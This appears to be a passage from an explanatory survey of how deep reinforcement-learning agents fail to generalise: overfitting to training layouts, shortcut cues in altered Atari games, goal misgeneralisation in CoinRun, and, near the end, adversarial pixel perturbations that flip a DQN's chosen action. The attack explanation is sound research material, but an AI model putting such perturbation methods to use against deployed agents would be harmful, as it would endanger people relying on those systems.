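A reflecting door that appeared in no simulation is a hard test for an agent. A much easier test only moves familiar dangers, so the lava looks the same and does the same harm but lies in a different cell. An agent that fails the easier test is unlikely to cope with new dynamics, new images or new kinds of hazard.

### Separating the layouts

In this test, the training and test layouts are drawn separately at random from the same distribution. If the agent does well in the training layouts but badly in the test layouts, it has overfitted, meaning that it has relied on details of particular layouts.

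Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, split a collection of gridworld mazes in this way. They used A3C to train agents to collect objects with positive rewards and avoid objects with negative ones. The best agents reached the highest possible reward in training whether they had 10 mazes or 10,000. In new mazes, the agents trained on 10 mazes did badly, and results improved with more training mazes.

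In another experiment, the researchers randomly flipped the sign of each object's reward and kept the flips fixed for each training maze. When the chance of a flip is one half, an object's appearance doesn't indicate whether to approach it, so an agent can succeed only by memorising the mazes. With small training sets, the agents still came close to the maximum reward. An agent can therefore get a near-perfect training score without learning anything general about which objects are harmful.

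Adding randomness to a test doesn't reliably expose overfitting. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues tried random starting positions and "sticky" actions, which sometimes repeat the previous move, and found that agents could overfit and still cope with both. Mnih and colleagues used a similar check in their Atari tests, where 5% of actions were random.

### Plain DQN on a small grid

Kenton and colleagues used the same split to test whether a DQN would avoid, in new layouts, a danger it had met many times in training. Their lava grids also contain walls, and they treat running out of time as an acceptable failure. The agent sees the whole grid in one version, while in the other it starts with a three-by-three view and uncovers the rest by moving around.

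The researchers trained agents on between 1 and 1,000 layouts, for a million episodes each, and repeated every experiment with nine different sets of initial weights. The plain DQN performed almost perfectly on 1,000 training layouts but still entered the lava in some new ones.

The paper gives the rates only as curves, so the axes are a rough guide to their size. The catastrophe axis runs from 0 to 12% of layouts, and the marks for solved test layouts in the main plot run from 25% to 75%. No method solved every new layout. Seeing the whole grid instead of a partial view helped agents solve more layouts, but their catastrophe rates were similar.

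Part of the failure may come from the network. It had three fully connected layers and no convolutional ones, so each input number had its own weights. In an open five-by-five grid, lava can lie directly to the agent's left in 20 different positions. A fully connected network isn't built to treat these positions as the same situation, whereas a convolutional filter that detects "lava to the left of the agent" works anywhere in the image. The experiment shows how a DQN can fail on raw colour values, but the rates might differ for the convolutional networks that most image-based agents use.

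Risk-averse training wouldn't necessarily help. An agent that solves every training layout gets a return of 1 in each, so its CVaR equals its mean at every α, but it may still enter the lava in other layouts. Kenton and colleagues didn't train a CVaR agent. Caution early in training, when the agent often falls into the lava, might have taught it to stay farther from it, but that is a guess.

### Nine networks and a blocker

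Kenton and colleagues tried several simple modifications of the DQN:

- dropout, which switches off a random fifth of the units during training so that the network can't depend on any one of them;
- an ensemble of nine separately trained networks, which takes the action with the highest average estimate;
- a majority vote among the nine networks;
- a blocker, which vetoes an action if it gives a catastrophe a probability above 50%;
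- the blocker and the averaging ensemble together.

Most of these entered the lava less often than the plain DQN, including when they had very few training layouts. None eliminated catastrophes.

Averaging the networks' value estimates protects against isolated mistakes. Suppose eight networks estimate the value of a step into the lava at −0.8 and the ninth wrongly estimates it at 0.9, while all nine put a step away from it at 0.5. An agent with only the ninth network would enter the lava. The average for the step into the lava is −0.61, so the ensemble moves away. Kenton and colleagues show a real case of this, in which one of their nine networks would have chosen the lava. But all nine learned from the same layouts. If those layouts never included some difficult arrangement of walls and lava, most of the networks may make the same mistake there, and then the average is wrong too.

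The blocker learned from the agent's own training record, with each state and action labelled by whether a catastrophe followed. When the blocker rejects an action, the agent tries its next-best one, and if the blocker rejects every action, the episode ends. With more than 100 training layouts, the agent with the blocker entered the lava less often than the plain DQN but also solved fewer layouts, possibly because false alarms ended some episodes early. In a blog post on the work, the Oxford research group OATML (2019) says that the modifications did not reduce the percentage of layouts solved, which overstates how well the blocker did on its own.

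Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how bad each failure is. If a delivery robot stops in the corridor, someone has to fetch it. Kenton and colleagues argue that in real settings avoiding catastrophes will matter much more than doing well in most environments.

### A jump that is fatal five steps later

The second experiment used CoinRun, the platform game with lava jumps mentioned earlier. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced it to measure overfitting. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right, past fixed and moving obstacles that kill it on contact. A program generates each level from a number, so the number of possible levels is practically unlimited. The agent receives a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels.

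Kenton and colleagues trained five agents on sets of 10 to 200 levels, using PPO rather than Q-learning. This time, combining the agents did not significantly reduce catastrophes.

OATML attributes the difference to timing. On the grid, the agent dies by moving into lava that is right next to it. In CoinRun, a jump can take about five steps to land, and the character can't change course in mid-air, so the network has to recognise the danger at take-off, when the image still shows the character on safe ground. To do that, it has to predict where the jump will end, which depends on the character's speed and the exact distances in a level it wasn't trained on.

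The same delay can make an ensemble harmful. Suppose half the agents would run and jump over a gap, and the other half would stop and wait for a moving obstacle to pass. Either plan is safe if the character completes it. If the ensemble switched between the two at random at each step, it would stick to one plan for five steps in a row only one time in sixteen, and otherwise the character might reach the edge at half speed. Averaging is less erratic than random switching, but the leading action can still change from step to step. The Oxford group suspects that this incoherence raised the chance of a catastrophe and cancelled the benefit of averaging. Their hypothesis fits both experiments, but they did not test it separately. Giving one agent control of each whole episode would keep the plans coherent but lose the averaging that helped on the grid.

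CoinRun's original reward also makes caution harder to learn. It rewards the agent only for reaching the coin, so a fatal fall and a harmless timeout both return 0. An agent that maximised CVaR would therefore have no more reason than a risk-neutral one to prefer the timeout.

### A warning from disagreement

An ensemble that can't prevent a catastrophe may still help to predict one. Kenton and colleagues tested whether the five agents' estimates could show when to call for human help. Each PPO agent has a value network, which estimates the return from the current state. The warning score combines the mean μ of the five estimates with their standard deviation σ:

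U = aμ + bσ

The designer chooses the weights a and b. Suppose the coin is worth 1, a is −1 and b is 1, so that low or conflicting estimates raise the score. The five estimates are 0.55, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.65 in one state, and 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 1 and 1 in another. Both states have a mean of 0.6, but their standard deviations are about 0.03 and 0.34, which gives scores of −0.57 and −0.26. With the alarm set at −0.4, only the second state triggers it.

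To evaluate the score, the researchers ran the agents on 1,000 unseen levels and varied the alarm threshold. A lower threshold catches more catastrophes but raises more false alarms. They plotted the rate of catastrophes caught against the rate of false alarms and summarised each curve by the area under it. An area of 1 means that every state shortly before a catastrophe scores higher than every other state, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

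The spread was most useful with 10 training levels and a one-step forecast, where it clearly improved on the mean alone. It added less with a ten-step forecast or with 200 training levels. Catastrophes were also much harder to predict within ten steps than within one. The spread may add less with more training levels because the agents learn from more of the same material and so agree more often, including in places where they are all wrong.

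The alarm is harder to use because its ten-step forecast is less accurate than its one-step forecast. If a jump takes five steps to land, a warning one step before the lava comes when the character is already falling. A ten-step forecast can give the warning before take-off, when a person could still intervene.

False alarms are another problem because most states are safe. Suppose a catastrophe follows one state in 200, and the alarm catches 90% of those states but also goes off in 5% of the others. In 10,000 states, it would give 45 correct alarms and about 500 false ones. A supervisor who has to respond to about eleven false alarms for every real one may soon stop paying attention.

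### How many layouts are enough

Kenton and colleagues deliberately worked with few environments, since realistic simulations are expensive to build. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues measured the effect of using many more. They trained PPO agents on CoinRun for 256 million steps and tested them on new levels without further learning. Some agents used the three convolutional layers of the 2015 DQN, as Stanko and Macek's Ice Lake agent did, and the others used a deeper network called IMPALA.

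| Training levels | DQN-style network, training | DQN-style network, new levels | IMPALA network, training | IMPALA network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 97.9% | 70.5% | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 72.5% | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

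The figures are percentages of levels solved. When trained on 100 levels, both networks solve almost every training level but fail on a third of new ones. Training on more levels gradually closes this gap, and the deeper network needs far fewer levels to close it. Its advantage appears only once the training levels are varied enough, since the two networks do equally well with 100.

Repetition helps explain why agents memorise levels. An episode lasts about 100 steps on average, according to OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, so 256 million steps are about 2.6 million episodes. An agent trained on 100 levels plays each one about 25,000 times, and one trained on 16,000 levels still plays each about 160 times.

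Even the best result is poor by safety standards. The agent solves 98.3% of new levels, so it fails on about one in 59, even after training on about two million different levels. The table doesn't separate deaths from timeouts, so it's unclear how many of these failures would count as catastrophes.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues trained agents on only 500 levels of CoinRun and could improve their results on new levels by using dropout, penalising large weights, covering random rectangles of the image with random colours, or rescaling the signals inside the network. Making some of the agent's actions random during training helped more than any of these. It reduced the gap between results on training levels and new ones but didn't close it, which fits the finding of Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues that randomness doesn't necessarily prevent overfitting.

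The number of layouts required also depends on the task. In randomly generated mazes where the agent sees only the cells around it, an IMPALA network with added memory solved 68% of new mazes after training on 1,000 mazes, 83% after 8,000, and 98% after 64,000.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to the 16 games of the Procgen collection. In almost all of them, PPO agents overfitted strongly to small training sets, and they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between their performance on those levels and on new ones. Larger networks did better on new levels, while the small DQN-style network almost completely failed to train on such varied levels.

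The researchers also presented levels as Atari games do, always starting the agent on the same first level and moving it to the next only when it succeeded. The agent became competent at the first several levels in most games, but when the researchers shuffled the order, they found that it had learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

An agent trained on a single layout is the least likely to cope with a new one. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) reports that agents trained on one level of a version of the game Zelda scored close to the maximum on that level, but often scored lower than random play on others. Training on four levels helped only marginally. Stanko and Macek's agent also trained on a single layout, Ice Lake. It uses a different learning method and plays a simpler game, so it might do better on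 a rearranged lake than these results suggest, but they give no reason to expect that it would.

Most of this evidence comes from PPO or A3C. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues also compared PPO with Rainbow, a Q-learning agent descended from DQN that includes C51's method of learning return distributions. With its usual settings, Rainbow struggled to learn anything useful on Procgen. After the researchers spread its training over eight parallel workers and averaged their updates, it improved greatly and significantly outperformed PPO in several games, but it was much less consistent across the collection. This suggests that varied layouts can destabilise Q-learning before overfitting becomes an issue, but it doesn't show how much Rainbow overfits to a small set of levels, because the researchers trained and tested both agents on the full range.

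Procgen's games are also deterministic, so, like the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, they don't test how an agent handles accidents that happen only some of the time.

### Tests that count crashes as well as score

More recent studies report harm separately from reward. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, trained driving agents with a form of PPO that keeps the average cost of collisions below a limit. The multiplier that penalises this cost normally rises only after collisions. They added a second term based on an off-the-shelf vision-language model, which compares each camera image with written descriptions of danger. The multiplier can then rise when the car is close to a barrier but has not hit it.

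On unseen scenarios of medium difficulty in the driving simulator MetaDrive, this cut the catastrophe rate from 41% to 26% over 100 episodes, a reduction with a 95% interval of 5 to 26 percentage points. Easy and hard scenarios showed no such gain. About a quarter of the medium episodes still ended in catastrophe, even though an episode counts as one only if its total cost exceeds four times the limit, a far more lenient standard than a single step into lava.

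The study also shows why safety results should be reported together with reward. On the hardest version of a racing task, with a cost limit of 25, one established method ended training with an average cost of 22.8 and a reward of 0.2. Tetteh and Fleming's best agent had nearly the same cost, 22.5, but a reward of 31.8. The cost figures alone would not show that the first method had learned almost nothing about racing.

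The researchers also found that some of their test scenarios duplicated training ones. MetaDrive provides only 100 scenarios by default, and some of the numbers they used to select test scenarios returned training scenarios without warning. They raised the setting to 10,000 to remove the overlap. They write that it would otherwise have masked any improvement in safety on new scenarios.

*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests a more severe change of layout. Its agents train with obstacles and goals placed towards the centre, then face arrangements drawn from a different distribution. Training with a wide range of cost limits helped the agents follow a chosen limit in the new arrangements. These agents adapt through experience in the test environment. This is useful where early mistakes are tolerable, but the adaptation could come too late in the single-episode deployment that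 Kenton and colleagues have in mind.

*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a safety layer to ordinary deep Q-learning (DQN) agents and to PPO agents in simulated traffic. The main task is merging onto a road, but the researchers also tested the layer on a highway, an intersection and a racetrack. Agents with the layer had fewer collisions than unconstrained agents on all three, by amounts that varied with the shape of the road. The researchers present this as a stress test, not as proof of universal transfer. Their summary averages the collision rates of DQN and PPO, so it doesn't show how much the DQN agents improved.

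## Failures when appearance or rules change

Besides testing agents on new layouts of familiar objects, researchers have tested them in games whose colours or rules differ slightly from the training version. Some of the worst failures follow changes that should make the game easier.

### How to recognise a shortcut

A shortcut is a cue that predicts reward in training but is not what the task depends on. To measure reliance on a shortcut, *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) uses a standard method: group examples by correct answer and cue, then subtract the average error from the error in the worst group. Suppose weak ice is blue in 98% of the training images that contain it and white in the rest. An agent that looks only for blue misses 2% of the weak ice overall but all of the weak ice that is white, a gap of 98 percentage points.

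If all the weak ice in training is blue, there is no weak white ice to compare it with, so the training record can't show whether the agent is relying on colour. An experimenter has to change the cue and see how the agent responds. In *Spurious Tool Use*, a language agent had learned to search the web for factual questions, which always came with a particular formatting cue. When the researchers added that cue to maths problems, the agent searched the web instead of running code.

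An agent can score lower after a change even if it did not use a shortcut. If the cars in a road-crossing game drive twice as fast, an agent that understands traffic may still get hit more often, and so would a person. A drop on an easier version is stronger evidence of a shortcut. An agent that waits for gaps between cars should be able to cross an empty road, so an agent that fails to cross must have depended on something else that the change removed. The experimenter still may not know what that was. The agent may have relied on one particular cue, or its network may give more or less arbitrary outputs for any unfamiliar image.

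### DQN in other modes of the same game

Many Atari games have several modes, which change the speeds, the sprites or what the player can see. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, trained DQN agents on the default mode for 50 million frames and tested them in other modes without further learning. They also trained agents from scratch in each of those modes for the same number of frames. The scores are averages over five runs.

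| Game and change | Trained on default mode | Trained on the changed mode |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway, more and faster traffic | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Freeway, cars that change speed | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Hero, starting at level 5 | 82 | 1,425 |
| Breakout, bricks hidden until hit | 43 | 68 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 259 | 754 |
| Space Invaders, aliens hidden until hit | 179 | 518 |

Most of these modes are harder than the default, so low scores alone would be weak evidence of poor transfer. For comparison, the last column gives the score the same algorithm reaches when trained on the changed mode. DQN can learn to play Space Invaders with moving shields, but an agent trained with fixed shields scored only about a third as much there as one trained with moving shields.

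Farebrother and colleagues also trained networks with dropout and a penalty on large weights, and these networks learned much faster when they continued training in a new mode of the game. That helps when the agent can be retrained, but not when it has to act correctly on its first attempt.

### Making the games easier

Delfosse and Blüml (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents on versions of games that were simpler than the original, or that differed only in ways that shouldn't matter, such as colour. They made these versions with their tool HackAtari, which changes values in the console's memory while a game runs. The full results list 32 variations across 17 games, though the paper elsewhere gives the number as 30.

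The study compared twelve kinds of agent. Six learn from pixels:

- DQN;
- MDQN, which adds a reward for keeping some randomness in its choices;
- i-DQN, which learns a series of value functions, each serving as the target for the next;
- C51, the distributional agent;
- PPO;
- IMPALA, an actor-critic method, after which the deeper network in the CoinRun tests was named.

The other six learned with PPO from information about the objects on the screen. The standard training length was 200 million frames of the original game, though some object-based agents had only 40 million. Many of the pixel agents were ready-made models from public collections.

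Each agent played 30 episodes of each version without further learning. At every step, the game had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. Delfosse and Blüml report the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the episodes. This makes the averages steadier, but it also discards the worst episodes, which a CVaR agent is supposed to improve.

To compare games with different scoring, the study uses an agent's lead over random play:

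change = (new lead − old lead) / |old lead|

In Pong, for example, DQN scored 19 in the original game and −15 in an easier version, while random play scored about −20.6 in both. DQN's lead over random play fell by 86%, from 39.6 points to 5.6.

The table applies this formula to the published scores for 28 of the 32 variations. It leaves out Fishing Derby and James Bond, which have no published random score, and Bowling, where random play beat five of the six pixel agents in the original game.

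| Agent | Median loss of lead | Variations in which it lost more than half |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 88% | 20 of 28 |
| i-DQN | 86% | 20 of 28 |
| MDQN | 78% | 19 of 28 |
| PPO | 76% | 17 of 28 |
| IMPALA | 48% | 14 of 28 |
| C51 | 44% | 8 of 17 |

C51's figures look better partly because no ready-made C51 models were available for several games, including Ms. Pac-Man and River Raid, where every other agent did badly. On the same 17 variations, DQN lost more than half its lead in 10, so learning a distribution made little difference. IMPALA held up better than the rest, but the agents came from different sources with different training code, so it is hard to attribute this to the algorithm.

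Turning the paddle and ball in Breakout red cut DQN's score from 123 to 4 and PPO's from 391 to 4. Turning all the blocks red harmed neither agent's score. The agents receive greyscale images, in which a red ball is a different shade of grey.

### Were the variations really easier?

To check, Delfosse and Blüml recruited people online to play 15 of the games. After 10 to 15 minutes of practice, each person played the original game for 15 minutes and then one variation for another 15. Of the 160 people who finished, the researchers kept 128, or eight or nine per game, after removing those who had stopped playing or had technical problems.

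The average human score was higher on the variation in 13 of the 15 games. In Frostbite, with the ice floes moved to easier positions, the human average rose from 1,373 to 7,540, while DQN's score fell from 5,431 to 198. The human average fell only in Bank Heist, from 269 to 242, and Ms. Pac-Man, from 997 to 674.

Everyone played the original first, and no comparison group played it twice, so some of the improvement may be due to practice. Practice could hardly explain a fivefold increase in 15 minutes, but it could explain a small one, such as the rise from 8 to 10 in Breakout.

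### Removing the danger

Variations that remove the danger are the most informative tests of an agent meant to avoid harm. In Freeway, a chicken earns a point each time it crosses a busy road, and in one variation all the cars stand still. In Kangaroo, the variation removes the enemies.

| Player | Freeway | Freeway, stopped cars | Kangaroo | Kangaroo, no enemies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 27 | 0 | 9,669 | 19 |
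| C51 | 32 | 0 | 7,456 | 6 |
| i-DQN | 33 | 0 | 14,269 | 15 |
| MDQN | 34 | 0.4 | 13,588 | 81 |
| PPO | 31 | 8 | 13,525 | 0 |
| IMPALA | 33 | 35 | 6,244 | 0 |
| People | 18 | 36 | 460 | 2,431 |

All four Q-learning agents cross a busy road about 30 times, but they almost never cross a road full of parked cars. They seem to have learned which moves go with which patterns of moving traffic, so they avoided cars well only while the traffic looked familiar. If they had learned the rule "go up unless a car is about to hit you", they would cross at least as often when the cars are parked.

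The scores don't record what the chicken did instead of crossing. It may have waited harmlessly in front of a parked car or repeatedly walked into one. In another variation, the cars stop at the edge of the screen. There, MDQN made 40 crossings, C51 34 and PPO 39, so these agents probably struggled in the earlier variation because cars blocked their way. But DQN made only 6 crossings and i-DQN none, and IMPALA dropped from 35 to 11, so no single explanation fits all six agents.

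A third variation, in which the cars keep moving but are all black, is a closer test of whether agents still avoid cars that look different. DQN's score fell from 27 to 10 and C51's from 32 to 18, while the other four agents kept at least 70% of theirs. An agent that plays poorly when there is no danger may therefore still avoid danger that looks new, but its poor play does mean that a long record of dodging cars is weak evidence that it recognises cars as the thing to dodge.

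The Kangaroo result is weaker evidence about avoidance. The player is supposed to climb to a captured joey but can also score by punching monkeys. An agent that scored only by punching monkeys would get nothing once they were gone, whether or not it had been good at avoiding them, because it would have learned the wrong goal.

### Watching the wrong paddle

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that Pong agents trained with PPO can learn to position their own paddle by looking at the opponent's. The computer-controlled opponent constantly follows the ball, so the height of its paddle nearly always indicates the height of the ball. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it playing as before, the agent failed even to catch the ball.

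The researchers had first looked at importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence the network's decision. The maps suggested sensible reasons for the agent's moves, since a Pong player might reasonably look at the opponent's paddle. But an importance map can show that a region matters without showing why, and the researchers found the shortcut only when they changed the game.

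In the 2025 study's easier version of the game, a "lazy" opponent stops moving after it returns the ball. DQN, C51, i-DQN, MDQN and PPO all won the original game on average but lost the easier version by 13 to 18 points. IMPALA still won, with 6 points instead of 9. People lost both versions but did slightly better against the lazy opponent (−12 instead of −15).

Training would not have corrected the five losing agents, because as long as the opponent follows the ball, watching the opponent leads to the same moves and the same reward as watching the ball. An agent that avoids lava by watching for another object that always appears beside it would be just as hard to detect until that object moved away from the lava.

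### Running past the coin

An agent trained with a policy-gradient method (the family that includes PPO) showed a related failure in CoinRun, a platform game with lava and moving obstacles. In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) moved the coin to random reachable places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

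The paper distinguishes this from a failure of capability, in which the character dies or gets stuck. Here the character competently jumps gaps and dodges enemies but goes to the wrong place. The agent had learned to handle obstacles by training on thousands of varied levels, but the coin was at the end wall in all of them.

An agent's scores can hide this kind of failure. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on solving the problem, reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels still collected the moved coin in 59% of new levels, while a baseline agent collected it in 55.5%. The coin often lies along the agent's route, and the small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive.

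More varied training helps a great deal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the coin placed at random within the last fifth of each training level, and the resulting agent coped with coins anywhere in the level. This fairly small variation was enough, presumably because "run to the wall" no longer worked as a substitute for "get the coin".

### Objections to these tests

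Some HackAtari variations may not simplify the game, which makes them less fair tests than Freeway and the colour changes. The Bank Heist variation replaces two banks with police cars and fixes the reward for each robbery at 50 points. All five pixel agents tested on it scored 0, but the human average also fell slightly. The Seaquest variation disables the enemies, which are a source of points as well as a danger. People adapted and averaged 12,192 points, so it was still possible to score, but the change removes much of what an agent was trained to pursue.

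A large drop in score can also be misleading, because the agent may still play well. IMPALA lost three quarters of its Breakout lead when the paddle and ball turned red, but its score of 76 was still more than seven times the human average. In Star Gunner, DQN's score actually rose, from 59,269 to 235,031, when one kind of enemy stopped moving.

A more basic objection is that training on one fixed game gives an agent no incentive to learn anything that would still work if the game changed. People already know what roads and balls are, while the network has seen only 200 million frames in which the ball was always the same shade. On this view, the results reflect the training data more than deep Q-learning, and the CoinRun experiment with the coin's position supports this. But explaining the failures this way doesn't make a fixed training environment, such as Stanko and Macek's Ice Lake, any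 safer.

### Possible remedies

Giving the agent objects instead of pixels protects well against colour changes. The table compares PPO trained on pixels with three of the object-based agents. The "Planes" agent receives a separate map for each type of object, and the object-list agent receives positions, sizes and types as numbers. SCoBots, which Delfosse and Sztwiertnia's team built in 2024, calculates relations such as distances between objects, and people can delete those that the agent shouldn't use. Each cell gives the original score followed by the score on the variation.

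| Variation | PPO, pixels | Planes | Object list | SCoBots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, red player | 99 → −1 | 97 → 96 | 87 → 87 | 51 → 51 |
| Breakout, red paddle and ball | 391 → 4 | 371 → 390 | 38 → 38 | 21 → 21 |
| River Raid, new colours | 16,186 → 368 | 7,990 → 8,042 | 2,175 → 2,175 | 2,230 → 2,230 |
| Pong, lazy opponent | 18 → −15 | 19 → 17 | 19 → −20 | 16 → 17 |
| Freeway, stopped cars | 31 → 8 | 33 → 19 | 31 → 0 | 30 → 41 |
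| Kangaroo, no enemies | 13,525 → 0 | 1,800 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

The last three rows are less consistent. The agent with a plain object list did even worse than the pixel agent against the lazy opponent, because its list included the opponent's exact position, which made the shortcut easy to learn. Delfosse and colleagues removed the shortcut in SCoBots by deleting the distance between the two paddles from the input. This works, but somebody has to know which cue to delete. SCoBots were also given their object information ready-made by a tool, so they never had to recognise objects themselves. They lost much of their ordinary skill in some games, as the Breakout row shows.

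Larger networks don't seem to be enough to prevent these failures. The PPO agent in the HackAtari study used the deeper IMPALA-style network, and its median performance loss was 76%. In Cobbe and colleagues' CoinRun tests, the deeper network did better only when the training levels were varied.

Image augmentation randomly alters the training images without changing the game. Cobbe and colleagues had some success with it in CoinRun by covering random rectangles of the image with random colours. Random recolouring is an obvious thing to try against the red boxer, but it is unlikely to fix the Pong shortcut, because the opponent's paddle would still be level with the ball in every recoloured image.

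Another approach is to train the vision networks before the agent learns to act. In *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, Piccoli, Li and colleagues (2025) trained several vision networks on a million frames of random play from each game, for example to pick out moving objects. They then froze these networks and trained a PPO agent to combine their outputs. Against the lazy Pong opponent, this agent won by an average of 13.6 points, while an ordinary agent lost by 12.6. In recoloured Breakout, it scored about 45, compared with 13 for the ordinary agent.

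An agent of this type scored about 350 to 400 in Breakout's original colours, so it still lost nearly nine tenths of its score when the colours changed. Its vision also depended heavily on the play it had seen beforehand. When prepared with random play alone, it reached only 100 in the original game, because random players rarely clear enough blocks to show what the late game looks like. Adding expert play raised this to 346. An agent that relied instead on Swin alone, a large general-purpose image network, lost every point at Pong.

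*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) takes a similar approach with robots, training controllers to predict what comes next in a form that should not depend on incidental features of the scene. Under changes of camera, lighting, background and sensor noise, its method had the highest average success rate among comparable systems, and its success rate fell much less. These controllers follow written instructions and don't use Q-learning, so it is unclear whether the idea would help a DQN.

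### Risk-averse agents have not taken these tests

None of these studies includes a risk-averse Q-learning agent. C51 comes closest, but it chooses actions by their mean return, and it failed on the stopped cars just as DQN did.

Risk aversion would not obviously prevent these failures. A CVaR agent estimates its low quantiles with the same network, and from the same image, as its mean. If that network has linked danger to the wrong cue, both estimates will be wrong. A cautious Freeway agent might even do worse on a road of parked cars, if it mistook them for a threat and waited. On the other hand, the two risk-averse IQN agents that beat the neutral one at Asterix and Assault may have learned more robust ways of staying alive, though nobody appears to have tested this.

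The check would be easy with an agent whose α can change after training. One could run the same network at α = 1 and α = 0.1 in both versions of Freeway and count collisions as well as crossings. An even simpler test would be to remove the weak ice from Ice Lake. An agent that recognises weak ice by sight should then go straight across at every α, while one that only avoids that region of the lake would still take the detour when cautious.

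## Failures under deliberately altered images

An attacker who tailors an image change to a particular network can ruin a DQN's play with a change too faint for a person to notice. The red paddle in the Breakout experiment, by contrast, was not meant to confuse a particular network.

### A false picture of an unchanged world

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes the threat as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in a true state s, and the attacker shows the agent an altered state from a permitted set B(s). The agent chooses its action from what it sees, but the reward and the next state depend on s. For images, B(s) usually contains every image in which each pixel differs from the original by at most ε. The common limit of 1/255 is one brightness level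 when brightness is scaled from 0 to 1 and stored in 256 levels.

When the dynamics change, such as when ice breaks more often than in training, the agent's observations are still correct. Random noise makes them wrong, but it isn't designed to mislead the agent. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) compares random and deliberate errors on a small map, where a deep Q-learning agent receives its position as two coordinates. The agent averaged 4.1 points with correct readings and 4.3 with random errors of up to 0.25 in each coordinate. When an attacker chose errors within the same limit to exploit that agent's way of picking actions, the average fell to −20.8. Random errors can also do harm. In a pole-balancing task, they cut the average from 500 to 291.

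### How a faint change reverses a ranking

Suppose an agent at the edge of a road values "wait" at 5.0 and "go" at 4.4. Its input is the usual stack of four 84 × 84 images, or 28,224 numbers. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the network is linear. Each number's weight in the value of "wait" is either 0.005 or −0.005, and its weight in the value of "go" has the opposite sign.

An attacker can lower the value of "wait" by about 0.55 (28,224 × 0.005/255) by moving each of the 28,224 input numbers by 1/255 in the right direction. The same changes raise the value of "go" by the same amount. "Wait" is now valued at 4.45 and "go" at 4.95, so the agent steps into the traffic. If the directions were random, the effects would mostly cancel, and each value would typically shift by about 0.003. The attacker's changes are the same size but shift each value 168 times as much, because 168 is the square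 root of 28,224.

Q-networks are not linear, but Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) note in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* that deep networks often behave almost linearly over surprisingly large ranges of input. An attacker with a copy of the network can therefore estimate whether to raise or lower each pixel's value.

### The first attacks on DQN

Huang, Papernot and colleagues trained agents on Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders with DQN and two policy-gradient methods, A3C and TRPO. They then altered the images that the trained agents received. In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001 cut the score by at least half. All three kinds of agent were vulnerable, but DQN agents tended to be the most vulnerable, especially in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

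A change of 0.001 is only about a quarter of a brightness level, so storing the image in the usual 256 levels would erase it. An attacker would therefore need access to the numbers inside the agent's software. Changing a few pixels by a large amount is easier to imagine outside a laboratory, and it did even more damage. In one Pong example, the change added what amounted to a fake ball below the real one.

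An attacker doesn't need the agent's own network. Huang and colleagues calculated alterations on one network and applied them to another that had learned the same game, sometimes by a different method. This worked less well than using the agent's own network, but it still lowered the score significantly in most games. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, also describes attacks that apply the same alteration to every frame, which proved more effective than altering each frame separately.

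### What the strongest attacker can do

Training on altered images, an obvious defence, failed when Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested it on a DQN playing Pong. Attacking half of the training frames lowered the agent's score without an attacker from 21 to 10, and the agent still lost every point under attack.

Their theory explains part of the difficulty. For a fixed policy, a Bellman equation that takes the minimum over permitted alterations gives the value under the strongest attacker. Finding the best policy against that attacker is harder. In their three-state example, the right action earns 1 point per step and the wrong one earns nothing. At γ = 0.99, the best policy without an attacker has a value of 100. If an attacker can show the agent any of the three states, it can trigger the wrong action every time, which reduces that policy's value to 0. An agent that ignores what it sees and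 chooses actions by coin flip gets 50 whatever the attacker does. In some problems no single policy is best in every state, so the designer has to give up value in some states to protect it in others.

They also proved that an attacker can reduce a policy's value by at most a constant times the largest change it can cause in the action probabilities. A DQN's action probabilities are all 0 or 1, so the loss is zero if no permitted image changes the chosen action. If any permitted image does change it, the bound is useless, because at γ = 0.99 the constant is about 19,800 times the largest reward, while no return can exceed 100 times that reward. A defence for a DQN should therefore aim to prevent altered images from changing which action it ranks highest.

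### Three ways to train a steadier Q-network

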